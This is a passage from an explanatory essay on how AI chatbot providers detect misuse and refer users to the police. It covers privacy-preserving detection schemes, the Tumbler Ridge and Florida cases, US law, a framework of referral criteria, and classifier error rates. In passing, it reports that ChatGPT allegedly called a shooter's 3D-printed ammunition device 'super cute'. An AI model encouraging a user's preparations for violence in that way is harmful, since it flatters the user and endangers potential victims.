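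Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, thinks OpenAI's design for detecting misuse without retaining enterprise data is feasible but hard to verify. He adds in *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), an article in the Chinese trade publication CBINEWS, that zero retention moves the burden of investigation to the customer instead of removing it.

Customers could get firmer evidence from confidential computing, in which the hardware isolates data while a program processes it, and from remote attestation, which lets an outsider check what program is running. In his talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work in this area, argues that such tools offer stronger guarantees than policy alone, but he lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining difficulties. Updates matter because a customer's check covers only the version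 of the program that was running at the time. 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试“私密推理”* (2026) reported that OpenAI began testing a related product, Private Inference, with a small group of customers in late November. It uses confidential computing to isolate customers' data while the model runs.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic's scheme for business customers also keeps the text from Anthropic's staff, but it sends flags to the customer's security team. Banks, hospitals and law firms told Anthropic that only their own staff were cleared to read material such as privileged legal documents and drug-safety reports. Wells Fargo described the arrangement as keeping "custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection".

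Customers choose separately whether to use their own storage, their own encryption keys and fully automated review. A business could presumably keep its data in its own cloud account and still let Anthropic's staff help with reviews.

| | Clio | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text is | With Anthropic | With the customer under zero retention; with OpenAI under Private Retention | In the customer's cloud account, if it chooses |
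| What the software produces | Topics and totals | Alerts about suspicious activity | Flags about suspicious activity |
| What the provider's staff see | Summaries, and individual accounts in safety reviews | Category and severity, with exceptions | No text, if the customer chooses fully automated review |
| Who investigates | Anthropic | The customer, though OpenAI can act on the alert | The customer |

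Sending flags to the customer makes sense when a thief has stolen an employee's login, because the customer is the victim and wants to know. It works less well when the customer is misusing the model, since a company planning a cyberattack would learn that it had been flagged.

Accounts of the scheme differ on how long customers must keep the data. The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models come with a new enterprise data retention policy* reports that customers can store it under their own retention policies, but *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* says the 30-day requirement remains. The second article also raises the question of whether someone suing an AI company could obtain logs from a customer's servers, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had addressed.

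Both business schemes mainly protect one company's secrets from another. Neither requires consent from the employee who types the prompts or from the patient whose records a hospital gives to the model.

### Whether software can invade privacy

In 2005, Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, defended government data mining in the *Washington Post*. He argued that a computer is not a sentient being, and that sifting by computer protects privacy because it keeps most of the data from reaching an intelligence officer. The philosopher Kevin Macnish similarly thinks that you lose privacy only when someone actually gains access to your information. If you leave your diary in a café and a stranger looks after it without opening it, you may be anxious, but on Macnish's view you haven't lost any privacy.

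There are good reasons to think that reading by software is less intrusive than reading by people. A chatbot can't answer without processing what the user types, and few people think a spam filter violates their privacy by checking their email. If the two kinds of reading were equally intrusive, every use of a chatbot would breach the user's privacy.

A closer comparison is *United States v. Place* (1983), in which the US Supreme Court said that letting a trained dog sniff luggage at an airport is not a search, because it reveals only whether the bag contains drugs. OpenAI's alerts, which consist of a category and a severity, look like an attempt to build the same kind of test. However, a dog reacts to the drug itself, while a classifier has to infer intent from words. Thelma Arnold's searches suggested illnesses that she didn't have. A flag can be wrong in the same way, and it still gives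 the provider information about a person who has done nothing wrong.

In a 2014 essay, the security expert Bruce Schneier rejected the comparison between computers and animals. He argued that you needn't worry when a dog sees you undressed because the dog won't affect how anyone treats you, but a computer can. The legal scholar Ryan Calo makes a related distinction between the unpleasant feeling of being watched and the use of someone's information against them. The second harm doesn't require a human observer. For example, software can close an account because of what its owner wrote about a brother, even if no employee saw the message.

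Schneier and Calo have the better argument where software can trigger action. In Macnish's example, the diary is safe with the stranger because nothing happens to its owner. If the café instead had a machine that read every diary left on a table and banned some of the owners, the owners would reasonably call that surveillance, even if the staff never looked.

Removing the human reader can leave a user worse off. Anthropic accepts that a person who reviews a flag can help by confirming real misuse and clearing false alarms. But a reviewer who can't see the text can't notice that the supposed attacker was a student doing homework. Someone falsely accused may prefer having a stranger briefly read the conversation to being banned on the basis of a category and a severity score.

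In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights held, in a case about British bulk interception, that the interference with privacy grows as the authorities move from collecting messages to having analysts examine them. The EU's Court of Justice had ruled a year earlier, in *La Quadrature du Net*, that automated analysis of everyone's phone and internet records is a serious interference even before anyone follows up a match. It allowed governments to order such analysis only when facing a serious threat to national security.

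These judgments concern governments, and companies screening their own services operate under different rules, but the courts' approach fits chatbots better than either extreme. Counting topics with strong privacy protection barely intrudes on anyone. Scanning that can flag users intrudes slightly on everyone and more on those it flags. The lack of a human reader may therefore reduce what a provider has to justify, but it can't replace users' consent. The Court of Justice also required a person to re-examine each match before the authorities acted against anyone. To meet that standard for its business customers, OpenAI would have to either let its own staff see the text or rely on the customer to check it.

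## When a conversation is reported to the police

A researcher who interviews people about drugs or violence at home will sometimes hear about a child in danger or a plan to hurt someone. Researchers usually decide before the first interview what they would report, and they tell participants, who can then decide what to say. The Common Rule requires a consent form to state how far the researcher will keep identifiable records confidential. In a typical form, the researcher promises confidentiality unless they learn of child abuse or believe that someone is about to come to serious harm.

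Outside those exceptions, American law helps researchers keep participants' information confidential. Since 2017 the National Institutes of Health has automatically issued a certificate of confidentiality to studies it funds that collect sensitive, identifiable information. Under the certificate, researchers must not hand over names or records for legal proceedings, even in answer to a subpoena, unless the participant agrees. They can still make reports that a law requires, such as reports of child abuse. If no law requires them to warn the police about a planned attack, they need the participant's consent to do so, which they can get by describing the exception in the consent form. Congress created the certificates in 1970 so that drug users would talk to researchers honestly.

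Researchers without a certificate have less protection. In 1993 Rik Scarce, a doctoral student in sociology, spent 159 days in jail in Washington State because he wouldn't tell a grand jury about his conversations with animal-rights activists he had been studying.

These arrangements depend on the researcher and the participant having met. A researcher who collects public posts has no consent form in which to state an exception. If they follow the conditions that Kosinski and colleagues set, they have also removed the names and may not restore them or contact anyone. To report a threat, they would have to break the conditions that justified collecting the data. A chatbot provider keeps the names so that it can act on what it finds. Two cases from 2026 show what can happen when a provider does or doesn't call the police.

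### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. According to one lawsuit, the account was flagged for "gun violence activity and planning" (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). Staff reviewed the account and OpenAI banned it but didn't tell the police. Van Rootselaar then opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for detecting returning offenders missed.

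On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. About two dozen other people were injured. OpenAI found her second account only after her name became public, and gave it to the police.

In a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence on February 26, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote that the company had not seen "credible and imminent planning" when it banned the first account. The people suing OpenAI allege that its investigators did find a credible threat against real people and recommended alerting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). In thirty complaints filed on September 2, they also allege that OpenAI's global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by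 Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond that Lehane had no part in the decision and that the investigators report to Kwon. No court has decided which version is right.

CBC News' *Family of Tumbler Ridge shooting victim suing OpenAI* reports that the first claim, on behalf of a 12-year-old girl whom the shooter severely injured, alleges that OpenAI "had specific knowledge of the shooter's long-range planning". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in the spring for not alerting the police. Because the company had screened the account, people could blame it for staying silent, a risk that a researcher counting topics in anonymous posts rarely faces.

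British Columbia is now suing OpenAI too. Its premier, David Eby, accused the company of walking away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). OpenAI has asked the California court to dismiss the victims' cases, arguing that they belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are. Weichel's *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026) quotes its argument that the shooting involves local policing, mental-health treatment, firearms rules and schools. The province's chief coroner has also ordered an inquest that will examine AI's role, according to JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*.

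On December 3, Jacqueline Scott Corley, a federal judge in California, ordered that Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT logs be released on December 8, except for conversations about making weapons and explosives. OpenAI had tried to keep all of them sealed. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), Corley noted that much of the material had already appeared in the press and that nobody in British Columbia had asserted a privacy interest in it. *Mother Jones* had reported, citing unnamed sources, that the chatbot called an ammunition device Van Rootselaar had made with a 3D printer "super cute".

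That exchange is relevant to how ChatGPT answered her. To judge the decision not to call the police, outsiders need to know what the reviewers could see in June 2025. Any logs from the banned account would help show this.

### An arrest in Florida

According to an arrest report, a woman in Florida told Claude on September 26, 2026, that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office. The next day she wrote that she had got a new gun. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic's software picked out the messages, a team of human reviewers reported them to law enforcement, and deputies detained the woman at home without incident. Court records list a felony charge from September 30, and the court set her arraignment, the hearing at which a defendant answers the charge, for November 2.

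The sheriff said she later described using AI like a "diary". That could matter in court, because the Florida law on written threats covers only messages sent in a way that lets another person view them, as TechSpot's *Florida woman used Claude as a diary* (2026) points out. A threat in a notebook that nobody else sees presumably wouldn't count. Claude isn't a person, but prosecutors could argue that the law covers messages to it because Anthropic's human reviewers may read them.

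If that argument succeeds, the monitoring that uncovers a threat also helps to make it a crime. This would give providers an odd incentive, because the more clearly they tell users that staff may read their chats, the easier those users are to convict. In response, the defence might cite *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), in which the US Supreme Court required prosecutors to show that a speaker at least consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take the words as a threat. A user who thought that only software would read the chat might not have consciously disregarded that risk.

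The statute was already controversial in the county before chatbots. *Felony or free speech* (McArthur, 2022) reported that it had led to the arrest of at least two dozen children there since the start of 2020, one of them at the end of fifth grade. A provider that reports a threat cannot control how broadly local law defines one or how eagerly local police enforce the law.

### What American law allows

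The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally stops companies that carry or store the public's electronic messages from disclosing the contents. Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026) set out the exceptions in *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified*. The main exception for proactive referral, which covers emergencies, lets a provider disclose messages to the authorities if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. It doesn't oblige the provider to report, though it leaves open whether some other rule imposes a duty to warn.

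The Act also permits disclosure with the user's consent, to protect the provider's rights or property, or when the provider inadvertently comes across something that appears to concern a crime. A company that scans conversations to find misuse would have trouble arguing that it found the evidence inadvertently.

Congress wrote the Act for messages between people, and it may not cover a conversation with a machine. OpenAI relied on it when it tried to keep the Tumbler Ridge logs sealed, but Corley found that the company had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. She did not rule that it can never apply. If later courts rule that it cannot, the Act will neither limit which conversations providers may volunteer to the police nor provide its other protections, and providers' own policies will become the main restraint.

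### How OpenAI changed its test

OpenAI has described its test for calling the police several times.

| When it applied | Where OpenAI described it | When OpenAI would tell the police |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Letter of February 2026 | It sees credible and imminent planning. |
| August 2025 | Public notice | Reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. OpenAI "may" then refer the case. |
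| February 2026 | Letter to the Canadian government | There is an imminent and credible risk, even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing. |
| April 2026 | Public notice | The same test, with small changes in wording. OpenAI now states that it does notify the police. |

OpenAI made most of the changes before the letter. O'Leary wrote that the company had begun refining its criteria with outside experts "several months ago" and had already made them more flexible. In the April notice, OpenAI mainly told ordinary users what it had told a Canadian minister in February. The notice did not include the criteria that staff use to assess the most serious cases.

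The new test is harder to apply than it looks. An imminent risk is one of harm that is about to happen, but a reviewer can now find one in a conversation with no mention of timing. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 to the police if it discovered the account today, although the attack was still eight months away when the account was banned. The conversations may have contained signs of something sooner. If they didn't, OpenAI now treats violence with no date as imminent, which may be sensible but isn't what most readers of its notice would understand. O'Leary was also writing with hindsight, since OpenAI now knows what the account's owner did.

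O'Leary also promised that OpenAI would set up direct contacts with the Canadian police, get better at detecting banned users who come back, and periodically check the thresholds at which its software flags possible violence. The software had flagged Van Rootselaar's first account but missed the second, so better detection of returning users might have given OpenAI another chance to act.

### Over 200 referrals

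On October 30, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. At more than two a day, such referrals have become a regular part of running ChatGPT.

*OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not disclose which countries and agencies received the referrals, how many concerned threats against particular people, how many led to arrests or charges, or how the total compares with earlier quarters. Without an earlier total, nobody outside the company can tell how much the looser criteria raised the number. The total also does not show how many users were dangerous, because that depends on how often the reviewers are wrong.

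OpenAI said that the referrals were disrupting violent plots and linked to two news reports as evidence. One was about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other was about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil whom the authorities accused of discussing with ChatGPT, over two months, plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. OpenAI may have gone through the FBI because the emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act covers disclosure to American authorities. The man spent 54 days in custody before his release on August 13 with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. That puts his arrest around June 20, so the referral would belong to the second quarter and would not be among the 200.

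If the accusation in the Brazilian case is true, the referral may have saved a child. But the man's lawyer denies that he is guilty and says that OpenAI gave investigators only what he had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If the replies were left out, the investigators couldn't see whether he was answering a question, continuing a story or ignoring advice to get help. Sending less of a conversation usually protects the user's privacy, but in this case the missing replies might have helped him.

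OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), the first is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026. OpenAI has not committed to publishing outcomes or error rates in it. Readers would learn far more from a count of referrals that the police found baseless than from another total.

### Eight conditions for a referral

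Until this autumn there was no detailed account of when a provider may justifiably report a private conversation without being asked. Cheon and colleagues produced one using Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. They divide a referral into five stages:

1. **Conversation.** The user writes to the model, and the company uses the words to produce an answer.
2. **Detection.** Software checks the same words for signs of risk and may attach a flag.
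3. **Review.** An employee reads the flagged text to decide whether to refer it.
4. **Referral.** The company sends some or all of the conversation to the police, perhaps with account details.
5. **Subsequent use.** The police pass the records to prosecutors and courts, and the purpose shifts from preventing harm to punishing someone.

They compare each stage with the original conversation instead of the stage just before it. Otherwise a series of small, reasonable steps could take someone's words from a chat window to a courtroom without anybody having to justify the whole change. They start from the principle that a company should use conversations only to answer the user and must justify any other use. They accept screening for abuse if the company discloses its scope and standards. They acknowledge that this principle is their own moral choice, and they didn't derive it from surveys of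 what users expect.

The proposed conditions for a referral draw on three sets of American rules on breaking confidentiality to prevent harm: the emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act, federal health privacy law, and California's rules for psychotherapists. Each condition has one of three strengths. A referral cannot be justified unless it meets every "required" condition. A company may depart from a "presumptive" condition only under a narrow exception that it has published in advance. A "recommended" condition improves the user's protection, but a referral can be justified without it.

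In October 2026 they applied the framework to 27 public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI. These included privacy policies, terms of service, safety notices and reports on government requests.

| Criterion | What it asks | Strength | What the companies disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Severity | Is there a risk of serious harm to life or physical safety? | Required | Only OpenAI limited referrals to such risks. |
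| 2. Imminence | Is the harm about to happen? | Presumptive | Only OpenAI limited referrals to imminent risks. |
| 3. Identifiable target | Is it apparent which person, place or group is at risk? | Presumptive | No company required this. |
| 4. Judgment | Does a person decide, from facts in the conversation, using factors the company has published? | Required | Only OpenAI stated that people decide. No company published the deciding facts. |
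| 5. Recipient | Do the police receive only cases of risk to others, and not self-harm? | Recommended | Only OpenAI stated this, in August 2025. |
| 6. Minimal information | Does the company disclose what types of information it sends, and send only what is necessary? | Required | Only Microsoft named the types and mentioned a limit. |
| 7. Subsequent use | Does the state separately control punishment for the conversation itself? | Recommended, for the state | Not assessed, because companies can't do this. |
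| 8. Notice | Does the company publish its criteria and procedure, and tell the user after a referral? | Publication required; telling the user recommended | Only OpenAI described both criteria and procedure. No company promised to tell the user. |

OpenAI does best in this table, but its results depend heavily on which of its documents applies. Its April notice limits referrals to imminent and credible risks of harm to others. Its privacy policy, updated in September, also lets it share personal data with governments to protect its rights and property, or when it decides that a user has broken its terms. Microsoft promises in one document to pass on only "limited information", but its general privacy statement has no such limit. Neither company explains which document prevails.

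Cheon and colleagues gave precedence to the document that deals specifically with referrals. If the general policies take precedence instead, none of the six companies limits referrals to physical danger or imminent harm, and none limits the information it sends. Either way, no company meets the conditions on targets, deciding facts or telling the user. Five of the six have a policy of telling users when a government asks for their data. A user might therefore learn about a warrant but not about a report the company made on its own initiative.

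The three people who judged the documents also wrote the study. They first treated the broad policies as controlling, then adopted the opposite rule and rejudged the seven affected items. In the end, all three agreed on 41 of 48 items. This agreement shows that they applied their rules consistently, but it can't show that they chose the right rules. A court or an angry user might well start from the privacy policy, which OpenAI updated more recently. OpenAI could settle the matter by adding a sentence to that policy, and the fact that it hasn't counts against reading the April notice as a firm limit.

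The grading also depends on the authors' judgement more than the borrowed rules might suggest. All three sets of rules require imminence in some form, but the study requires it only by default, because a strict rule would miss someone who has bought a gun for an attack but not chosen a day. The study also requires a human reviewer, which none of the three does. Both choices seem right for chatbots, where software is the first to flag a user, but existing law doesn't settle either one.

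### The two cases under the eight criteria

For Tumbler Ridge, the criteria can only be applied to a referral that OpenAI didn't make. The facts below come from public statements by OpenAI or the plaintiffs and, for Florida, from press accounts of the arrest.

| Criterion | Tumbler Ridge, June 2025 | Florida, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Met if the flag concerned planned gun violence, as a lawsuit alleges | Met, since the alleged threat was a shooting |
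| Imminence | Not shown; the attack came eight months later | Unclear; no date, but a reported new gun |
| Identifiable target | Disputed; plaintiffs allege a threat to "real people" | Met, since the message named a sheriff's office |
| Judgment | A person reviewed the account, but OpenAI had not published the deciding facts | A person reviewed the messages, but Anthropic had not published the deciding facts |
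| Recipient | Police suit a risk to others | Police suit a risk to others, though the office under threat also investigated |
| Minimal information | OpenAI sent nothing | Unknown; Anthropic's terms set no upper limit |
| Subsequent use | No prosecution | The messages themselves are the basis of the charge |
| Notice | OpenAI's notice about referrals came two months later | Anthropic's policy mentioned reports to prevent serious harm but not the procedure |

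Anthropic's referral looks reasonable on the facts in the arrest report. Under the study's criteria, a conversation can be reported without a known attack date if it reveals concrete preparations and a human reviewer confirms that the user intends to attack and has a realistic chance of carrying it out. A named target and a new gun come close to meeting those criteria, provided the reviewers had reason to believe the user. Under the study's examples, a message saying "I want to kill them", with no plan or means, would not justify a referral.

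In the Tumbler Ridge case, whether the same exception would have supported a call to the RCMP depends on what Van Rootselaar wrote in the first account. A description of getting a weapon for an attack would have been enough, even with no date or school named, but violent scenes with no sign of preparation would not have been.

Read literally, though, the framework makes both referrals unjustified whatever the conversations contained, because it requires companies to publish the deciding facts and none has done so. None of the six can currently justify any referral made on its own initiative, even one that stops a shooting. Cheon and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, and it can't be right. If a reviewer reads that someone will attack a school tonight, the company's failure to publish those facts is no reason to stay silent. It would be better to treat publication as a duty the company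 owes all its users, and to criticise the company for neglecting it while accepting that an urgent report can still be justified. Researchers likewise owe participants advance notice of the limits of confidentiality, but nobody would expect an interviewer to ignore a planned killing because the consent form had omitted them.

### Where to set the threshold

Tumbler Ridge is a strong case for a lower threshold. Banning the account did not stop Van Rootselaar from using ChatGPT or getting a gun. People who plan attacks may never tell a chatbot the day or the place, so a test that requires those details will miss them. The police can also know things that a provider doesn't, such as earlier calls to the same address or a complaint from a school, and a report that looks weak by itself may be alarming when combined with that record. An unnecessary police visit is also usually much less harmful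 than a death.

Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, also objects to letting companies set the threshold. Marple told Bond that the only people examining these safety systems are those who profit from them, and would prefer a law requiring companies to report violent threats. Such a law would at least apply to every provider, but it might also push them to report anything doubtful, because they could be punished for failing to report a threat but not for a mistaken report.

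One argument for a higher threshold is that the provider sees only text. People write violent things because they are angry, frightened or working on a novel, and a reviewer who has never met them must guess which. A referral is also hard to undo. The woman in Florida faces a felony charge over messages she allegedly wrote to a chatbot, and the Brazilian farmer spent almost eight weeks in custody. Providers also operate in many countries whose police and courts differ greatly, but Cheon and colleagues found no document that set different criteria for different places.

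Reporting more conversations to the police may not prevent more harm. American platforms must already report child sexual abuse material they find, and Cheon and colleagues cite a study of that system that found poor-quality reports and overloaded police. If officers receive many vague reports about chatbot users, they may give less attention to an urgent one. A low threshold for reporting could also lead people to stop confiding in chatbots.

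A provider has options between banning an account and calling the police. Cheon and colleagues would use warnings, account restrictions and referrals to counselling for most conversations that raise concern. OpenAI announced in October that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when someone seems fixated on hurting another person, and that the company may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. Such measures would suit someone who is venting, but they would probably do little to stop someone who has already bought a weapon and can open a new account.

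How much evidence a provider should have before reporting a conversation depends on what the police do with the report. A provider can reasonably report on fairly thin evidence if an officer will visit, talk to the person and check for weapons, but it should have much stronger evidence if the report leads straight to a felony charge for the words themselves. At present, a reviewer cannot know which will happen.

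Cheon and colleagues would have a judge review any attempt to punish a user for the reported conversation itself, though the police could still use it as evidence of other crimes under the ordinary rules. They model this on American limits on using addiction-treatment records against patients. They classify the safeguard as recommended rather than required because only the state can provide it, but it would make a lower threshold for reporting much easier to defend. Research has a precedent in certificates of confidentiality, which prevent a court from using a study's records against a participant without the participant's consent, even after a researcher has warned the police.

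## False alarms, missed cases and self-censorship

The premise that observation carries little risk leaves out the harm that mistakes can cause. A researcher who misreads one anonymous post makes a total slightly inaccurate, but a provider that misreads a conversation may ban someone who did nothing wrong or report them to the police. If the provider misses a real threat, the intended victim gets no warning. Users may also avoid sensitive subjects because they know someone might read their conversations, and they lose something by doing so even if the software never flags them.

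### When the target is rare

A system's sensitivity is the share of real cases that it flags. Its false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags by mistake. Precision is the share of its flags that are right, and it depends on the other two and on how common real cases are:

precision = (s × p) / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

Here *s* is the sensitivity, *f* is the false-positive rate and *p* is the proportion of users who are real cases.

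In an invented example, a chatbot has 10 million users, 10 of whom are planning violence, so the base rate *p* is one in a million. A classifier flags 90% of the planners and 0.1% of everyone else, which comes to 9 planners and about 10,000 harmless people. Fewer than 0.1% of the users it flags are planning violence, even though it judges 99.9% of harmless users correctly.

Suppose human reviewers then keep 90% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones. That leaves about 8 planners and 100 harmless people, which raises precision to about 7.5%. If a provider reported all of them, it would still report about twelve harmless people for each planner, and it would miss two of the ten planners.

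The false alarms happen because planned violence is rare, not because the software is poor. If one user in 100 were sending spam, a classifier with the same error rates would be right about roughly 90% of the users it flagged.

Classifiers usually produce a score, and someone has to decide how high a score triggers a flag. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a free model that gives developers a score for each category of harm and a yes-or-no flag. A lower threshold flags more people planning harm, but also more harmless people. The figures below are also invented, and are based on the same reviewer performance as before.

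| Threshold | Planners caught by software | Harmless users flagged | Left after review | Planners missed in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 1%, or 100,000 | 9 planners, 1,000 harmless | 1 |
| Middle | 90% | 0.1%, or 10,000 | 8 planners, 100 harmless | 2 |
| High | 50% | 0.01%, or 1,000 | 4 or 5 planners, 10 harmless | 5 or 6 |

Moving from the middle threshold to the low one would catch about one more planner and put another 900 harmless people on the list. To reduce both errors at once, a provider needs a better classifier or more information about each user, and getting that information usually means keeping more of their conversations.

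Real reviewers would probably do worse than the ones in this example. With 100,000 flags to check, they would have less time for each, and a realistic murder scene that fools the software may also fool a tired employee. The example also counts each user only once. If the 0.1% false-alarm rate applied to every conversation and the errors were independent, someone with 460 conversations, the average in the ChatGPT data donation study, would have a 37% chance of at least one false flag. In practice the errors would probably cluster, so fewer people would face a false flag, but the software might flag some users, such as crime novelists, every week.

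### Measurements from an image classifier

In November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier that looks for child sexual abuse material in images. It also published a model card (OpenAI, 2026), a document that explains how the company built and tested the model. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) calls it the first model card for a classifier of this kind. ROOST makes free safety software and connected one of its tools to the classifier.

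OpenAI estimated from images users had uploaded that the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool and find roughly the same number of abusive ones. Its flags were about twice as likely to be right, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). This improvement is relative, so the share of correct flags could have risen from 5% to 10% or from 40% to 77%. But if 52 flags now contain about as many abusive images as 100 did before, no more than about 52 of the earlier 100 can have been right. Roughly half of the older tool's flags, or more, were therefore false alarms.

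Other companies tested the new classifier before its release. At fal, which runs image-generating models, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material, leaving 28% unconfirmed. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, but this doesn't measure precision, because a company may not ban someone even when the flag is correct.

ROOST points out that a classifier's precision on a test set can differ greatly from its precision on real traffic. This happens because precision depends on how common abusive images are. A classifier with 90% sensitivity and a 0.1% false-positive rate has a precision of 99.9% if half the test images are abusive, but only about 8% if one image in 10,000 is abusive. A company could truthfully advertise 99.9% precision to a customer whose reviewers would then find that about 92% of flagged images are false alarms.

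The model card also breaks down detection rates by group. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, report that the main detection signal caught 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. A single average for sensitivity would have hidden this gap. If real images resemble the test set, abuse of Black children is more likely to go unnoticed. Such unequal protection is a matter of justice in the Belmont Report's sense.

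Rodriguez and colleagues praise OpenAI for publishing the gap, because other developers of such classifiers don't publish model cards, so nobody can tell whether their products do better. Without error rates, safety teams set thresholds incorrectly and send human reviewers to the wrong places, according to Tech Policy Press's *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*.

Outsiders know much less about threats in text. Cheon and colleagues cite Christakis (2026), who found that providers largely do not disclose the error rates of their police referrals. Figures on successful appeals would be a poor substitute, because many people whose accounts are closed by mistake open another, and someone whose name has gone to the police can't appeal if nobody tells them.

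### Why intentions are harder to judge than images

*Combating online child sexual exploitation and abuse* describes two methods OpenAI has used to find abusive images. Hash-matching finds copies of images already identified by OpenAI's staff or by Thorn, a child-safety organisation. For images that may be new, OpenAI has used a classifier from Thorn. A match is strong evidence because someone has already examined the picture. A new image requires a judgement, but most of the evidence is in the picture itself, and possessing such an image is a crime in most countries whatever the owner's motive.

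Whether a message is misuse often depends entirely on the user's motive. A worried parent, a thriller writer and a future attacker might all ask how quickly police usually reach a school. A reviewer can look for earlier chapters of the thriller, but an attacker can also claim to be writing one. Someone who is only venting may choose a chatbot to avoid alarming a person who would take them seriously.

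A developer also needs examples to train and test a classifier. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children gave OpenAI controlled access to material from past cases for its image classifier. Few people plan attacks in chatbot conversations, so there can't be a similarly large archive of such conversations. A provider also can't easily find out how many planners it misses by sampling unflagged conversations. In the invented example, the software misses one planner among nearly 10 million unflagged users, and staff would have to read the private conversations of millions of people to have a good chance of finding that person. A provider may therefore learn of a miss only after someone has been hurt, as OpenAI did with the Tumbler Ridge attacker's second account.

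The harm from a false alarm depends on what follows it. Cheon and colleagues cite a warning by Marks (2019) that automated detection of suicide risk on social media can lead to confrontations with the police or unnecessary commitment to hospital. OpenAI's new response to attempts to find child abuse material in ChatGPT starts more gently: the user gets a warning and an offer of help, loses the conversation, and can't use ChatGPT for 24 hours. An innocent person could put up with that once. But repeated violations may lead to account closure or a report to the authorities, so OpenAI needs to be sure that several flags on one account are not the same mistake repeated.

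### Searching and reading after Snowden

In June 2013 newspapers began to publish documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), about the agency's internet surveillance. Researchers have used the publicity to study the "chilling effect", in which people avoid lawful activities because they fear what may happen if someone is watching.

Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, tracked views of Wikipedia articles from January 2012 to August 2014. The 48 articles covered subjects such as al-Qaeda, car bombs and the Taliban, which Penney took from a list of keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media. The method, an interrupted time series, fits one trend line to the months before an event and another to the months after it. In its usual form the model is:

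views in month *t* = a + b·t + c·D + d·(t − T)·D + error

*T* is the month of the event, and *D* is 0 before it and 1 afterwards. The coefficient *c* measures any sudden change in level and *d* measures any change in slope, so the model can distinguish a sudden fall from a decline that had already begun.

The Signpost's *Recent research* (2017) reports that Penney found an immediate drop in traffic of over 30% and a change in the later trend that suggested a lasting effect. Motherboard's *Snowden's Surveillance Leaks Made People Less Likely to Read About Surveillance* gives 20%, which probably comes from a simpler comparison of average traffic before and after. Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016) reports that traffic fell further for subjects that survey respondents considered especially sensitive. One would expect this if fear of surveillance caused the drop.

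But Penney's study was observational, so events other than the NSA revelations may have affected the traffic. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 had presumably raised interest in terrorism shortly before the revelations, so some of the fall may have been a return to normal. According to the Signpost, Wikimedia's combined counts of desktop and mobile views go back only to 2015, so Penney's data may also have missed readers who switched to phones. A gradual switch would not explain a sudden fall, though, let alone a larger fall for more sensitive subjects.

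An earlier paper by Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker, from 2014, compared Google searches for 282 terms in eleven countries before and after the revelations, using people's ratings of how sensitive each term was. Searches fell for terms that the raters thought might get someone into trouble with the US government. A 2017 version covered 41 countries and 523,340 observations, and also found a fall in searches for personally sensitive terms, according to the literature review in *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*, by Festic, Büchi and colleagues. Google's public data give each term's popularity relative to all searches, on a scale from 0 to 100, so the study can't measure how many searches people abandoned. Penney adds that the study covered a short period and had only approximate control groups.

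Not all of those searches disappeared. Festic and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Rosso and others that found that use of DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises more privacy, rose after June 2013. Penney cites Sören Preibusch, who examined Bing searches and use of the anonymous browser Tor and found that changes in behaviour "faded quickly". An experiment by Yoan Hermstrüwer and Stephan Dickert found little evidence that the risk of embarrassing disclosures had a chilling effect, though participants had partly chosen their own exposure.

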